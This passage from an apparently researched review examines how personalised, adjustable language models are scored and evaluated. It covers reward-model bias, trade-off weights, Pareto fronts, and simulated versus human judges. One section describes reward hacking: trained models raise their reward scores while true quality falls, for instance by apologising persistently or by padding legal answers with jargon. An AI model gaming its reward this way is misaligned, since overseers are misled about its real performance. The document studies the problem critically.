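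The same difference exists in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities p and q that a Gemma model and a Llama model assign to each token, using the quantity

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The logarithms make the score positive for tokens that are more likely under Llama than under Gemma, and the factor in front gives less weight to tokens that neither model would produce. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap was generally larger for larger models.

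Something else about the published reward models could explain these results, so the team trained its own. They started from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model and used identical data and settings. Over training on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed, but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. On a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset the gap. When they added Qwen, a Chinese family of models, its gap from Llama persisted even after that many. A pair of published reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text and may preserve its leanings too. A reward model trained on one community's choices may well have far fewer comparisons than any of these.

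This means that the label on a Pareto front's axis doesn't fix what the axis measures. Suppose two teams train helpfulness scorers on the same comparisons, one starting from Llama and the other from Gemma. An adjustable model answers a question about taking a job far from home. At one setting its answer stresses independence, and at another it stresses family ties. One team's scorer could score the first answer higher and the other team's scorer the second, yet both teams' plots would label the axis "helpfulness".

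It is uncertain how often this happens with full answers, because Christian and colleagues mostly scored single words, though they cite earlier work that found the same qualitative pattern in longer responses. Researchers could check their own plots with little extra compute by rescoring the saved answers with a reward model trained on the same data but built on a different base model.

### Telling a reward model whom to score for

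If a reward model's default suits some groups better than others, one remedy is to tell it whose preferences to apply. Elle tried three kinds of added text: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with the answer filled in. The added text changed alignment only slightly (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target group better without it. On a second test of stereotypes, it made two models more likely to favour the stereotyped sentence and one less likely.

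Fuller information can help more, at least with newer scorers. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The researchers picked 18 respondents with varied values and combined each with 16 sets of style preferences, such as long or short answers and a warm or cold tone, which gave 288 user profiles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote pairs of answers with opposite stances on questions such as whether to believe in God, then rewrote them in the different styles. The scorer receives about 200 statements about a person's values and four about their style preferences, and has to pick the answer that fits. Because the design fixes which answer is correct, the researchers could run 165,888 comparisons without asking anyone to choose.

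The best scorer's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with the full one. With only the relevant statements, the best models exceeded 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only pairs that GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, judged correctly when also given only those statements. Still, the result shows that the answers contained the necessary information and that the scorers failed to use a long profile properly.

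The 75% came from a general language model acting as a judge. The two trained reward models reached only 56 to 63% with the full profile, where guessing gives 50%. Reward models of this kind usually supply the axes of a Pareto front.

When values and style conflicted and the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, all six scorers favoured the matching style, by an average margin of 33 percentage points. For a religious user who likes warm answers, a scorer could therefore rank a warm answer that plays down faith above a cold one that affirms it. An adjustable model that changed only its tone might get a high "personalised" score without matching the user's values any better.

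Without a profile, the scorers favoured secular answers and, less strongly, answers that put self-expression above economic and physical security. Only 29% of the survey's roughly 94,000 respondents shared this combination of values, while 41% combined traditional values with a concern for security. The scorers' secular preference seems at odds with Elle's finding about Southerners with less formal education. But the audits used different reward models and different material, and a scorer can match one group's spread of answers to Pew questions and still favour secular paragraphs. An audit's result may therefore not apply to other scorers or other questions.

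The value profiles come from real respondents, but those respondents never chose between the answers. Three annotators checked a sample of 200 answers and found that nearly all expressed the intended value and style. Their check isn't evidence that a traditional respondent would pick the answer the designers marked as correct.

Examples of people's choices may steer a reward model better than descriptions of the people. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that takes a set of past choices as input, so its scores change with the examples without retraining. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples grew. A developer could supply choices made by a group's members instead of a sentence naming the group. The gain was measured on benchmark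 pairs, so a separate test would be needed to show whether some Brazilians' choices predict those of others.

### Gaining score without gaining quality

These audits score answers that already exist. Training a language model against a reward model adds another problem, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the result as over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising as optimisation pressure grows, while actual quality stalls and eventually falls.

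A reward model's score can be written as s = q + e, where q is quality as the relevant people would judge it and e is the reward model's error. Training that raises s can raise either part. If quality falls by 0.3 and the error grows by 0.8, the average score rises by 0.5, and a plot that uses the same reward model shows this as an improvement. New test prompts don't solve this, because the reward model is likely to make the same error on them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The language model in training came to apologise persistently, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed.

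Recent experiments still show the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to answer medical questions, using a cheap language model as the training judge to score each answer against a checklist. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger language model from another company both graded answers to a separate set of test questions. Both grades rose at first, but the stronger judge's grade peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's grade climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's grade fell 21.5 points from its peak. Anyone who looked only at the training judge's grades would have kept the last version of the model instead of a better, earlier one.

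A fixed bias in either judge would only shift a whole curve up or down, so it can't make the curves diverge like this. But the stronger judge is still a language model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its errors might change as the answers change. To reduce the divergence, they leave out a random part of the checklist at each training step. On the science questions, leaving out about half reduced the fall to 16.4 points but didn't prevent it.

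When questions have known correct answers, researchers can check a reward model's scores without a second judge. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning earned rising rewards while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon. There is no answer key for what suits a particular community, so a similar decline there would be much harder to notice.

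### When a biased scorer still ranks methods correctly

There is a good reply to all this. Most papers on adjustable models compare methods, and a comparison needs the right order more than the right numbers. For methods A and B,

s(A) − s(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

If the reward model overrates both by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the order is correct. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that adds a constant to the true reward also ranks individual outputs perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring of several can't systematically lower their quality. Adding a constant also leaves hypervolumes unchanged if the reference point moves with the scores. Even with unequal errors, the order is correct if the difference between the errors is smaller than the true difference in quality. Methods that start from the same language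 model and train equally hard against the same scorer have a fair chance of meeting this condition.

A reward model may rank two methods in the wrong order if one has exploited it more than the other. Suppose that A's true quality is 0.60 and B's is 0.55, and that the reward model overrates A by 0.20 and B by 0.30. It then scores B at 0.85 and A at 0.80, even though A is better. This could easily happen if B trained for longer against that reward model, or if A never trained against it. Rescoring the answers with other reward models, as Lee and colleagues did for MAESTRO, can expose the difference in overrating.

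Errors also fail to cancel when two methods, or two settings of one model, differ in a trait that the scorer rewards regardless of what users want. Five of the six scorers that Ghate and colleagues tested favoured long answers, so a setting that adds detail could score higher even for users who want brevity. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that reward models for image generation gave scores that varied with the race and gender of the people shown, and that optimising for those scores changed who appeared in the images. A method that optimised harder could shift the images further, and part of its higher score would come from that shift.

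With stakeholder groups, q depends on who is judging. Suppose a reward model scores method A at 0.70 and method B at 0.65. Secular users would give the same scores, but religious users would give A 0.50 and B 0.65. The reward model therefore ranks the two methods correctly for secular users but not for religious users.

Rescoring with a second reward model won't necessarily reveal this. The six scorers in EVALUESTEER came from several developers but largely agreed on half of the ten survey questions that define the value profiles. They all favoured answers that gave God little importance and expressed little national pride, so a second scorer could easily make the same error about religious users as the first. Independent evidence has to come from members of the group, and researchers have begun to collect it by comparing reward models' scores with the choices of PRISM participants in each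 country.

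## Theory: whether a group's preferences can be expressed as trade-off weights

Even if every reward model scored its quality exactly as a group's members would, a developer would still not know whether any setting of an adjustable model suits the group. The group's preferences would also have to be expressible as trade-off weights over the measured qualities, and someone would have to find those weights. In Lemma 1, Rame and colleagues state conditions under which a suitable setting exists.

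### What Lemma 1 guarantees

The lemma has two premises. The first is that the interpolated models cover the Pareto front: for every undominated combination of average rewards that fine-tuning could reach, some mixture earns the same rewards. The second is that the user's true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy rewards,

R̂ = Σ μᵢRᵢ, where the μᵢ are the user's trade-off weights.

Some mixture is then optimal for that user.

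The proof is short. Take the network that is best for the user among all those that fine-tuning could produce. If another network dominated it, that network would have a higher weighted sum, which contradicts the choice of the first. So the user's best network lies on the front. By the first premise, some mixture earns the same rewards, so the user values it equally. (If the user gives a quality no weight at all, a dominating network might only tie, but then it can take the first one's place.)

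The lemma doesn't guarantee that the best shares equal the user's trade-off weights. Rame and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which each reward falls with the square of the distance from the network that maximizes it. The best shares are then proportional to μᵢηᵢ, where μᵢ is the user's weight on reward i and ηᵢ is how steeply that reward falls. If the first reward falls four times as steeply as the second, a user who weighs them equally needs shares of 0.8 and 0.2. An interface that used the weights as shares would give this user equal shares instead.

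The idea that mixtures cover the front is only a working hypothesis. Rame and colleagues bound the loss from using mixtures in a somewhat more general case, where steepness can differ from parameter to parameter. Suppose the user weighs two rewards equally and each specialised copy beats the other by the same margin on its own reward. If the two rewards' steepness differs by at most a factor of two for every parameter, the best mixture falls short of the best possible network by at most 3% of that margin. With a factor of ten, the limit is 17%.

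They also expect interpolation to do worse when rewards conflict strongly. When they added a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality in their image-generation experiment, the results got worse. This is a problem for the claim about diverse groups, because an adjustable model is most useful where objectives conflict.

### Needs that a weighted sum cannot express

In a weighted sum, enough of one quality always makes up for a shortage of another, at a fixed rate. Someone might instead need a harmlessness score of at least 0.5 before anything else counts, and above that level care only about helpfulness. With scores written as (helpfulness, harmlessness), this person prefers (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.4), because the second option is too harmful. The same person prefers (0.9, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.9), because both are safe enough and the first is more helpful. If the weights sum to 1, the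 first choice requires a weight on helpfulness below 0.29 and the second requires one above 0.43, so no trade-off weights fit both.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) treats this pattern as normal. It draws on the idea of satisficing, in which people maximise what matters most to them and accept anything above a threshold on the rest. Its method applies this idea while a language model generates text, maximising one reward and keeping each of the others above a set threshold.

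A person with a threshold may still find a suitable interpolated model. The proof of Lemma 1 uses the weighted sum only to show that a dominated network can't be the best one, and that is true of any preference for which a higher score is never worse. If the mixtures cover the front, one of them suits this person too, but trade-off weights won't identify it.

That reasoning works only if the person cares about average scores. A parent choosing a homework assistant might want every answer to score at least 0.5 on harmlessness. Suppose one setting scores 0.6 on both qualities for every answer. Another averages 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, but half its answers score 0.9 on harmlessness and the other half score 0.3. The second setting dominates the first on the plot, yet the parent should choose the first.

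The proof also assumes that nobody dislikes a measured quality. A group that finds jokes disrespectful would prefer the less humorous of two equally helpful models, even though the more humorous one dominates it on a plot of helpfulness and humour. The developer would need a negative weight on humour or a separate objective for seriousness.

Rame and colleagues concede that weighted sums are limited, but report that interpolation also helps when the user's reward is not linear. Their evidence comes from the image-caption experiments, where they also scored mixtures of two networks on metrics that are not weighted sums of the two word-overlap measures used in training. Mixtures beat both specialised networks, and the best share depended on which training measure the new metric resembled. But all these metrics have a lot in common because they compare a caption with the same human-written ones,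 and none has a threshold. The result is therefore encouraging for users whose preferences differ mildly from a weighted sum, but weak evidence about the parent.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, replace the weighted sum with a library of about ten utility functions, each a small neural network that turns a response's scores into one number. Extra helpfulness can raise that number a little when harmlessness is low and a lot when harmlessness is high, but a higher score can never lower it. Training makes the functions differ so that they represent different patterns of preference. The researchers label each training response with the function under which it ranks highest relative to other responses, then fine-tune a single language model to produce that response when the prompt includes the function's index. Because the functions apply to individual responses instead of averages,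 they could in principle represent the parent's minimum.

The system can match a user to a function in two ways. In the first, the user states trade-off weights, and the system converts them into target scores and picks the function that gives those scores the highest utility. This is questionable because the functions may not share a scale, so one that gives high values to everything could win for that reason alone. In the second, the user rates some example responses, and the system picks the function that comes closest to the ratings. Either way, the user gets the nearest match among about ten functions, which an algorithm generated for variety without data on what people want.

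When Cheng and colleagues replaced the non-linear functions with linear ones, the fronts remained good but were somewhat worse. Both sets of fronts used reward-model scores, so the gap doesn't show that people's preferences are non-linear. The researchers also ran a study in which 12 volunteers compared the new model with an earlier conditioned model, Rewards-in-Context, and preferred the new model's response in 46 of 60 votes. However, the volunteers all judged the same five pairs, on prompts such as a funny explanation of quantum computing for a 12-year-old, and the instructions described the task as finding out which responses people find more humorous. None of the volunteers received a response matched to their own preferences.

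### Qualities missing from the plot

Utility functions can't help with a quality that no reward model measures. Suppose a religious group gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4, harmlessness 0.2 and affirmation of faith 0.4, but a developer measures only the first two. The table shows the three settings on the developer's front and a fourth model that the developer could have offered.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Affirmation of faith | Value to the group |
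|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful end of the front | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Middle of the front | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Harmless end of the front | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Fourth model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

On the developer's plot, the fourth model is at (0.5, 0.5). The middle setting dominates it, so it adds nothing to the hypervolume and the developer would discard it. The group would value it at 0.66 and the best setting on the front at 0.46. This doesn't contradict Lemma 1, because the group's true reward is not a weighted sum of the two proxy rewards.

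This can happen even when faith is far from the group's main concern. If the remaining weight is still split two to one between helpfulness and harmlessness, the fourth model is the group's best option once affirmation of faith has a weight above 0.2.

A missing objective matters less when it correlates with the measured ones, as the extra caption metrics did, because a mixture can then improve it by accident. In the example, however, affirmation of faith is equally low across the front, so moving along the front does not change it.

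Rame and colleagues suggest continually adding new and diverse proxy rewards so that weighted sums cover more of what people want. Their caption experiments support this as a practical method, since each additional specialised network extended the range of metrics on which the mixture did well. But a developer has to know what is missing before training a reward model for it. The plot of measured scores doesn't show this, but people's choices can provide a clue. If members of the group consistently favour one kind of response over another that scores equally on every measured objective, they care about something the scores leave out.

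### Finding the trade-off weights

If the measured qualities are the right ones and a weighted sum is close enough, the most direct way to find a group's weights is to ask its members. This is easy, but the meaning of "70% helpful" depends on the reward models' scales, and people may not know their own priorities in such terms. Still, *PEARL* (2026), a method for tracking changing preferences, reports that the values PRISM participants state carry information about how they rate responses.

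A second way is to try several settings, as Rame and colleagues suggest, and keep the one whose outputs members of the group like best. Because members judge the finished model, this method doesn't rely on the weighted sum, and it finds a good setting for the person with a threshold if one is among the candidates. Its drawback is that the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of ten percentage points, there are 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. This wasn't a problem in the caption experiments, which used a formula to score outputs, but a community panel couldn't rate a thousand models.

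Learning weights from comparisons needs fewer judgments, because each choice bears on every setting at once. The usual model is a version of Bradley-Terry in which the reward models supply the scores and only the person's weights are unknown:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( Σ wₖ[rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)] / τ ).

A larger τ means less consistent choices. Suppose one response leads by a point on helpfulness and trails by a point on harmlessness, and a person picks it in 80% of such comparisons. A helpfulness weight of 0.85 with a τ of 0.5 fits these choices, but so does a weight of 0.70 with a τ of 0.29. More comparisons of the same kind can't show which is right, so the test also needs pairs that differ only in helpfulness. If the responses differ by a point, the person should pick the more helpful one 84% of the time under the first explanation and 92% under the second.

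*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to set the shares of an interpolated model. The method starts from a prior that treats all objectives alike, updates it with a user's choices, and uses the average weights under the updated distribution as the shares. The paper tests it on summaries of radiology reports, image captions and stories, with 16 to 29 specialised networks per task. After 100 choices, the method's outputs beat those of an equal mixture in 92%, 77% and 64% of decided comparisons respectively. The method also beat a language model that inferred the weights from a written description of the user, winning 60%, 72% and 59% of decided comparisons. This suggests that choices are a better source of weights than descriptions.

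The users, however, were language models playing characters, and in the main tests the same models gave the feedback and judged the results. In the only human check, one of the researchers judged outputs while following two different descriptions.

Shen and colleagues state that correct trade-off weights need not be the best shares. They also fine-tuned a separate model on each simulated user's choices and compared it with the interpolated model. On captions, the interpolated model won only 8% of decided comparisons with 100 choices and 16% with 500. On summaries with 500 choices, it won 58%. So for some tasks, a user's choices contain information that no mixture chosen this way has used.

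### Learning the objectives from people's choices

If developers don't know which qualities matter, they can try to learn the objectives from choices as well. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start with an existing reward model, which represents each prompt and response as a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). They learn a matrix A that converts this list into a much smaller set of basis scores. Person i's reward is

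rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · A e(x, y),

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. Training fits A and everyone's weights together, so that the rewards predict each person's choices. For a newcomer, A stays fixed and a few choices determine the weights. If many people favoured responses that affirm faith, one of the basis scores could come to reflect it without anyone having named it in advance.

The basis scores have no names, and interpreting them would take further work. Bose and colleagues propose training a language model for each basis score so that the scores can be used with methods like Rewarded Soups.

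Bose and colleagues tested LoRe by having it predict choices it hadn't been trained on. One test used simulated users, each a random mixture of ten reward models. The other two used real people's choices, one from 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and the other from 1,286 PRISM participants. On PRISM, they reported 71.0% accuracy for LoRe, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model trained on everyone's choices. They didn't have anyone judge newly generated responses, and they point out that the people in such datasets aren't available to do so.

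The PRISM result has not held up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected the published figures.

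Eldagla and colleagues then fitted a related model that allows negative weights and splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, the shared part raised accuracy by about three percentage points over the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The personal part gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

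To check whether the method could detect personal differences, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial disagreement between two sets of PRISM users, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real differences of that form and strength would probably have shown up, but the researchers caution that weaker preferences, or ones that the reward model's internal representation encodes differently, could still exist. PRISM also has about a tenth as much data per person as Community Alignment. The researchers fitted weights to individuals, so a difference between countries that is too faint to detect in one person's choices might still be detectable when the choices of hundreds of people are pooled.

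*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method with people judging new outputs. The method also learns basis rewards, then estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 comparisons, each chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. Real users preferred the adjusted responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. This is better evidence of usefulness than predicting old choices, but it doesn't by itself show that the personal weights mattered, because a style that everyone likes better would also beat the default.

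### One setting for a whole group

Methods for finding one person's weights may not work for a group. Shen and colleagues apply their method to an individual or to a group whose members share preferences, but members of a country or a religion may want very different things.

Suppose a group consists of Ana, whose weights for helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.9, 0.1), and Ben, whose weights are (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). A model has three settings, which score (0.9, 0.2), (0.58, 0.58) and (0.2, 0.9) on helpfulness and harmlessness. With the average weights, the middle setting is worth 0.58 and the other two are worth 0.55, so the developer gives the group the middle one. Neither member likes that setting best. Both value it at 0.58, but Ana values the first setting at 0.83 and Ben values the third at 0.83.

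If Ana and Ben must share one setting, the middle setting gives them the highest average value. This is because, when preferences are weighted sums, the average of the members' values always equals the value calculated with their average weights. But an adjustable model can give each of them their own setting, which would raise the average from 0.58 to 0.83.

Averaging can also leave a minority with the setting that is worst for them. If seven people share Ana's weights and three share Ben's, the average weights are (0.66, 0.34) and the first setting scores highest. The seven get 0.83 and the three get 0.27, which is less than half of what the three would get from the middle setting.

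A group's average can be a useful starting point for a member the developer knows little about. In the experiments on Community Alignment, personal adjustments based on only five comparisons predicted new users' choices about one percentage point less accurately than the shared weights alone. But the average is a poor final setting if members differ as much as Ana and Ben do. Two people who both weigh the objectives equally have the same average weights as Ana and Ben, yet the middle setting suits them perfectly. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know how much the members' weights vary, or how many members would choose the group's setting for themselves.

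## Evaluations by simulated users and instructed raters

To find out which setting a group's members would choose, researchers have to recruit and pay participants. This takes time and must be repeated for each new version of the model, so many researchers use stand-ins. Some have a language model play the user or judge responses on the user's behalf. Others pay people to check responses against a written criterion, such as whether a child could follow them. Both methods produce win rates and ratings that look like users' judgments, although no user has judged the responses.

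*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) calls a judgment first-person when the intended user makes it, and third-person when someone else makes it from a description of that user. A retired teacher who picks the explanation she likes better gives a first-person judgment. A student or language model told to pick the one that "a retired teacher who likes short answers" would prefer gives a third-person judgment.

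### Two panels for Personalized Soups

In 2023, Jang and colleagues had a language model and paid raters judge the same systems. They defined three dimensions, each with two opposed preferences:

- Expertise: a primary-school pupil can easily understand the response, or only a PhD student in the field could.
- Informativeness: the response is concise, or it leaves out no background information.
- Style: the response is friendly and funny, or it is unfriendly.

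Taking one preference from each dimension gives eight combinations, each representing one user. The researchers started from Tulu-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and compared six systems. Three were simple baselines: the unmodified model, the same model with the preferences written in its prompt, and a model given standard preference training for general quality. The fourth was trained on example answers for all six preferences. The fifth was a conditioned model, trained with reinforcement learning to follow the combination in its prompt. The sixth was an interpolated model made from three specialist models, one for each requested preference.

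The test used 50 open-ended prompts. A judge compared two responses on each of the three preferences, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the response with the higher total won. A response that is friendlier and more concise but harder for a child to follow therefore wins overall, even if a child can't understand it. Win rates exclude ties.

GPT-4 judged all 400 pairings of a prompt and a combination. Twenty-four crowdworkers also judged the systems, and their counts total 240 for each pair of systems, or 30 prompts per combination.

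| Comparison | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated model, average win rate against the other five | 55.23% | 55.29% |
| Conditioned model, average win rate against the other five | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Interpolated model against conditioned model | 53.04% | 43.79% |
| Plain prompting against standard preference training | 62.19% | 47.27% |

GPT-4 ranked the interpolated model first and the crowdworkers ranked the conditioned model first, but neither result settles which is better. In the direct comparison, GPT-4 favoured the interpolated model by 174 to 154, with 72 ties, and the crowdworkers favoured the conditioned model by 86 to 67, with 87 ties. If a fair coin decided the untied comparisons, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten for GPT-4 and about one time in seven for the crowdworkers.

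The panels differed more over plain prompting, but the crowdworkers' 47.27% is doubtful. The overall counts in the paper's appendix give 54.4%, while the appendix's counts for the eight combinations, added together, give 36.7%. All three figures are below GPT-4's 62.19%, so GPT-4 rated prompting more favorably than the crowdworkers did. Because the three figures fall on both sides of 50%, it is unclear whether the crowdworkers preferred prompting to standard training.

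GPT-4 had also supplied the comparisons that trained the reward models, so its favorable judgments may partly show that the trained systems had learned GPT-4's own criteria for "friendly" or "concise". This applies to the interpolated and conditioned models alike, so it doesn't explain why the two panels ranked them differently.

The crowdworkers are a check on GPT-4, but they chose according to instructions rather than their own preferences. In four of the eight combinations, the instructions were to prefer an unfriendly response, so a crowdworker might have correctly picked the ruder of two replies but hated to receive it. Crowdworkers could also mark both responses as bad, but the researchers counted this as a tie, so the win rates don't show how often neither response was acceptable.

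A response can also meet every assigned criterion and still be poor. In a later test, Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles. This required training two new specialist models for the interpolated model, but fully retraining the conditioned one. GPT-4 favoured the interpolated model in 59.06% of decided comparisons. One prompt asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, and called for a sassy, informative answer for a child. The interpolated model replied that ancient Greeks and Romans had used bananas to send love letters. A judge who considers only reading level, detail and tone has no reason to penalise that reply. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which responses were more helpful in general, the model trained with standard preference training ranked first.

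### MATO and written preference profiles

Model judges with written criteria remain in current use. In May 2026, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, presented a way to balance several preferences without any training. Before choosing each token, MATO runs the same network with each preference in the prompt separately, and once more with all of them together. It then multiplies the resulting probabilities:

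π′(token) ∝ π(token | all preferences) × Π π(token | preference k)^wₖ.

The trade-off weights wₖ start at the user's values and change as the response grows. For each preference, MATO keeps a running score Rₖ, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more likely the text so far is with that preference in the prompt than without it. Each weight is proportional to its starting value times exp(−Rₖ/τ), where τ controls how far the weights can move. Suppose two preferences start at 0.5 each, their running scores are 2 and 1, and τ is 1. The weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the preference with the lower score gets more influence over the next token. A further step pushes the probabilities away from those of the unprompted network.

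Luo and colleagues tested this on 945 queries, each with four written preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 on one preference at a time, following a rubric and an instruction to ignore everything else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, repeated the scoring. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. OPAD is an earlier method that also adjusts token probabilities. A response "meets all four" if it scores at least 3 on every preference.

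| Method | Average score, GPT-4o | Average score, Claude | Meets all four, GPT-4o | Meets all four, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 3.66 | 3.09 | 43% | 25% |
| Preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.61 | 70% | 47% |
| OPAD | 4.28 | 3.70 | 74% | 50% |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.70 | 75% | 51% |

The judges rank the methods in broadly the same order, which makes it less likely that the ranking reflects one judge's quirks. Their scores differ in level, however. MATO satisfies the whole profile three times out of four by GPT-4o's scores, but only about half the time by Claude's. Most of the improvement over the unprompted model comes from writing the preferences in the prompt. MATO's advantage over the prompted baseline rises from 0.02 points with two preferences to 0.37 with six, then shrinks to 0.18 with ten, when MATO's average has fallen to 3.15.

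Some responses scored high even though a user probably wouldn't want them. One query was a request for a sentence containing the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit". MATO's response began with those five words strung together, then described children gathering around benches. It scored 4 for vivid style and 5 for background knowledge. Luo and colleagues measured general helpfulness separately, and on Qwen3-8B MATO scored slightly higher than the unprompted model, so this case may not be typical.

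More importantly, these profiles don't come from real people. The dataset assigns preferences to queries at random, with equal trade-off weights, and its list of tones includes "self-pitying" and "touchy". No people took part in the evaluation either. The researchers acknowledge that they checked MATO's running scores only against model judges, which doesn't establish agreement with human judgment.

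### Agreeing on a criterion and agreeing with a person

Developers often defend a model judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model judge and human annotators scored 2,830 pairs of responses against written, personalised rubrics and favoured the same response in 97.5% of them. For *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students read a user's profile and picked the more personalised and useful response. A model judge matched their majority choice 90% of the time. The people in both studies were also judging responses meant for someone else, so their agreement with the model shows that it reads a rubric or profile much as other readers do.

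Simulated users agree less with real users' own choices. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of real people and asked which of two options each person had chosen. GPT-4 was right for 72.8% of choices between responses in PRISM and 63.5% of answers to Pew survey questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. It was right 94.6% of the time on Reddit posts, but one option openly displayed a trait from the person's description, so the task was close to checking which option showed that trait.

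A better judge would not have solved this, because the profiles didn't contain enough information. On 300 of the survey items, the majority vote of three crowdworkers given the same profiles was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Suppose a judge correctly identifies the response that fits a profile 90% of the time, and the person wants that response 65% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge picks the person's choice in 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 62% of cases. A judge that always identified the fitting response would raise this only to 65%.

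Fuller profiles of the same kind added little. GPT-4 correctly predicted about 63% of the survey answers from the full profile and 59% from the least informative trait alone. On PRISM, its accuracy was about 73% with either, which suggests that it was mostly predicting which response people in general would like. Asking GPT-4 for its confidence helped more. When its stated confidence was at least 80%, it was right on 91% of PRISM choices, but this covered only 120 of 991 cases. A developer who keeps only those cases gets a more accurate judge for the people who are easy to predict.

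These 2024 results come from older models, but newer results are similar. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that survey answers generated from demographic descriptions predicted individuals no better than simple statistical baselines did, and that they stereotyped the groups.

Past choices can also help a model predict a person's judgments, particularly when the person explains them. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also answer "neutral". A language model that knew nothing about the annotator reproduced 50% of the helpfulness judgments and 45% of the harmlessness ones, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 56% and 58% in the recommended set-up, in which the model saw eight of the annotator's past judgments with spoken reasons for each. Records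 of clicks and reading time often made predictions worse.

Some of the gain came from using the annotator's own examples, which made the simulations about three to four percentage points more accurate than another annotator's examples did. Yet across the study, the simulations did not reliably beat a rule that always guesses the annotator's most common answer. Inconsistent annotators would limit the accuracy of any simulation, but the researchers didn't ask annotators to repeat their judgments, so it is unknown how much higher accuracy could go.

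### Whom the simulations fit worst

He and colleagues found that annotators were hardest to imitate when they often disagreed with the others or, especially for helpfulness, often answered "neutral". On the 20 to 23% of items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the simulation correctly predicted their answer only 36 to 37% of the time. This is a serious weakness for testing adjustable models, because people with unusual preferences have the most to gain from their own setting.

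Models also simulate some demographic groups less accurately than others, at least when they have to hold a conversation as the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with an AI agent. They compared the agent's success rates with real and simulated users at six levels of difficulty, then averaged the absolute gaps. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for the White speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

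The differences between countries are less certain than the difference between American dialects. Each group had about 40 people doing four tasks each, which gives roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level. With samples that small, chance alone would produce an average gap of around 8 points even for a perfect simulation. The researchers had also removed identity cues from the tasks, so the simulated users had no dialect or nationality to imitate, and the figures show which people the default simulated user resembles least. The figures measure whether the agent completed a task, so a similar success rate wouldn't show that the simulated user likes the same responses as real users.

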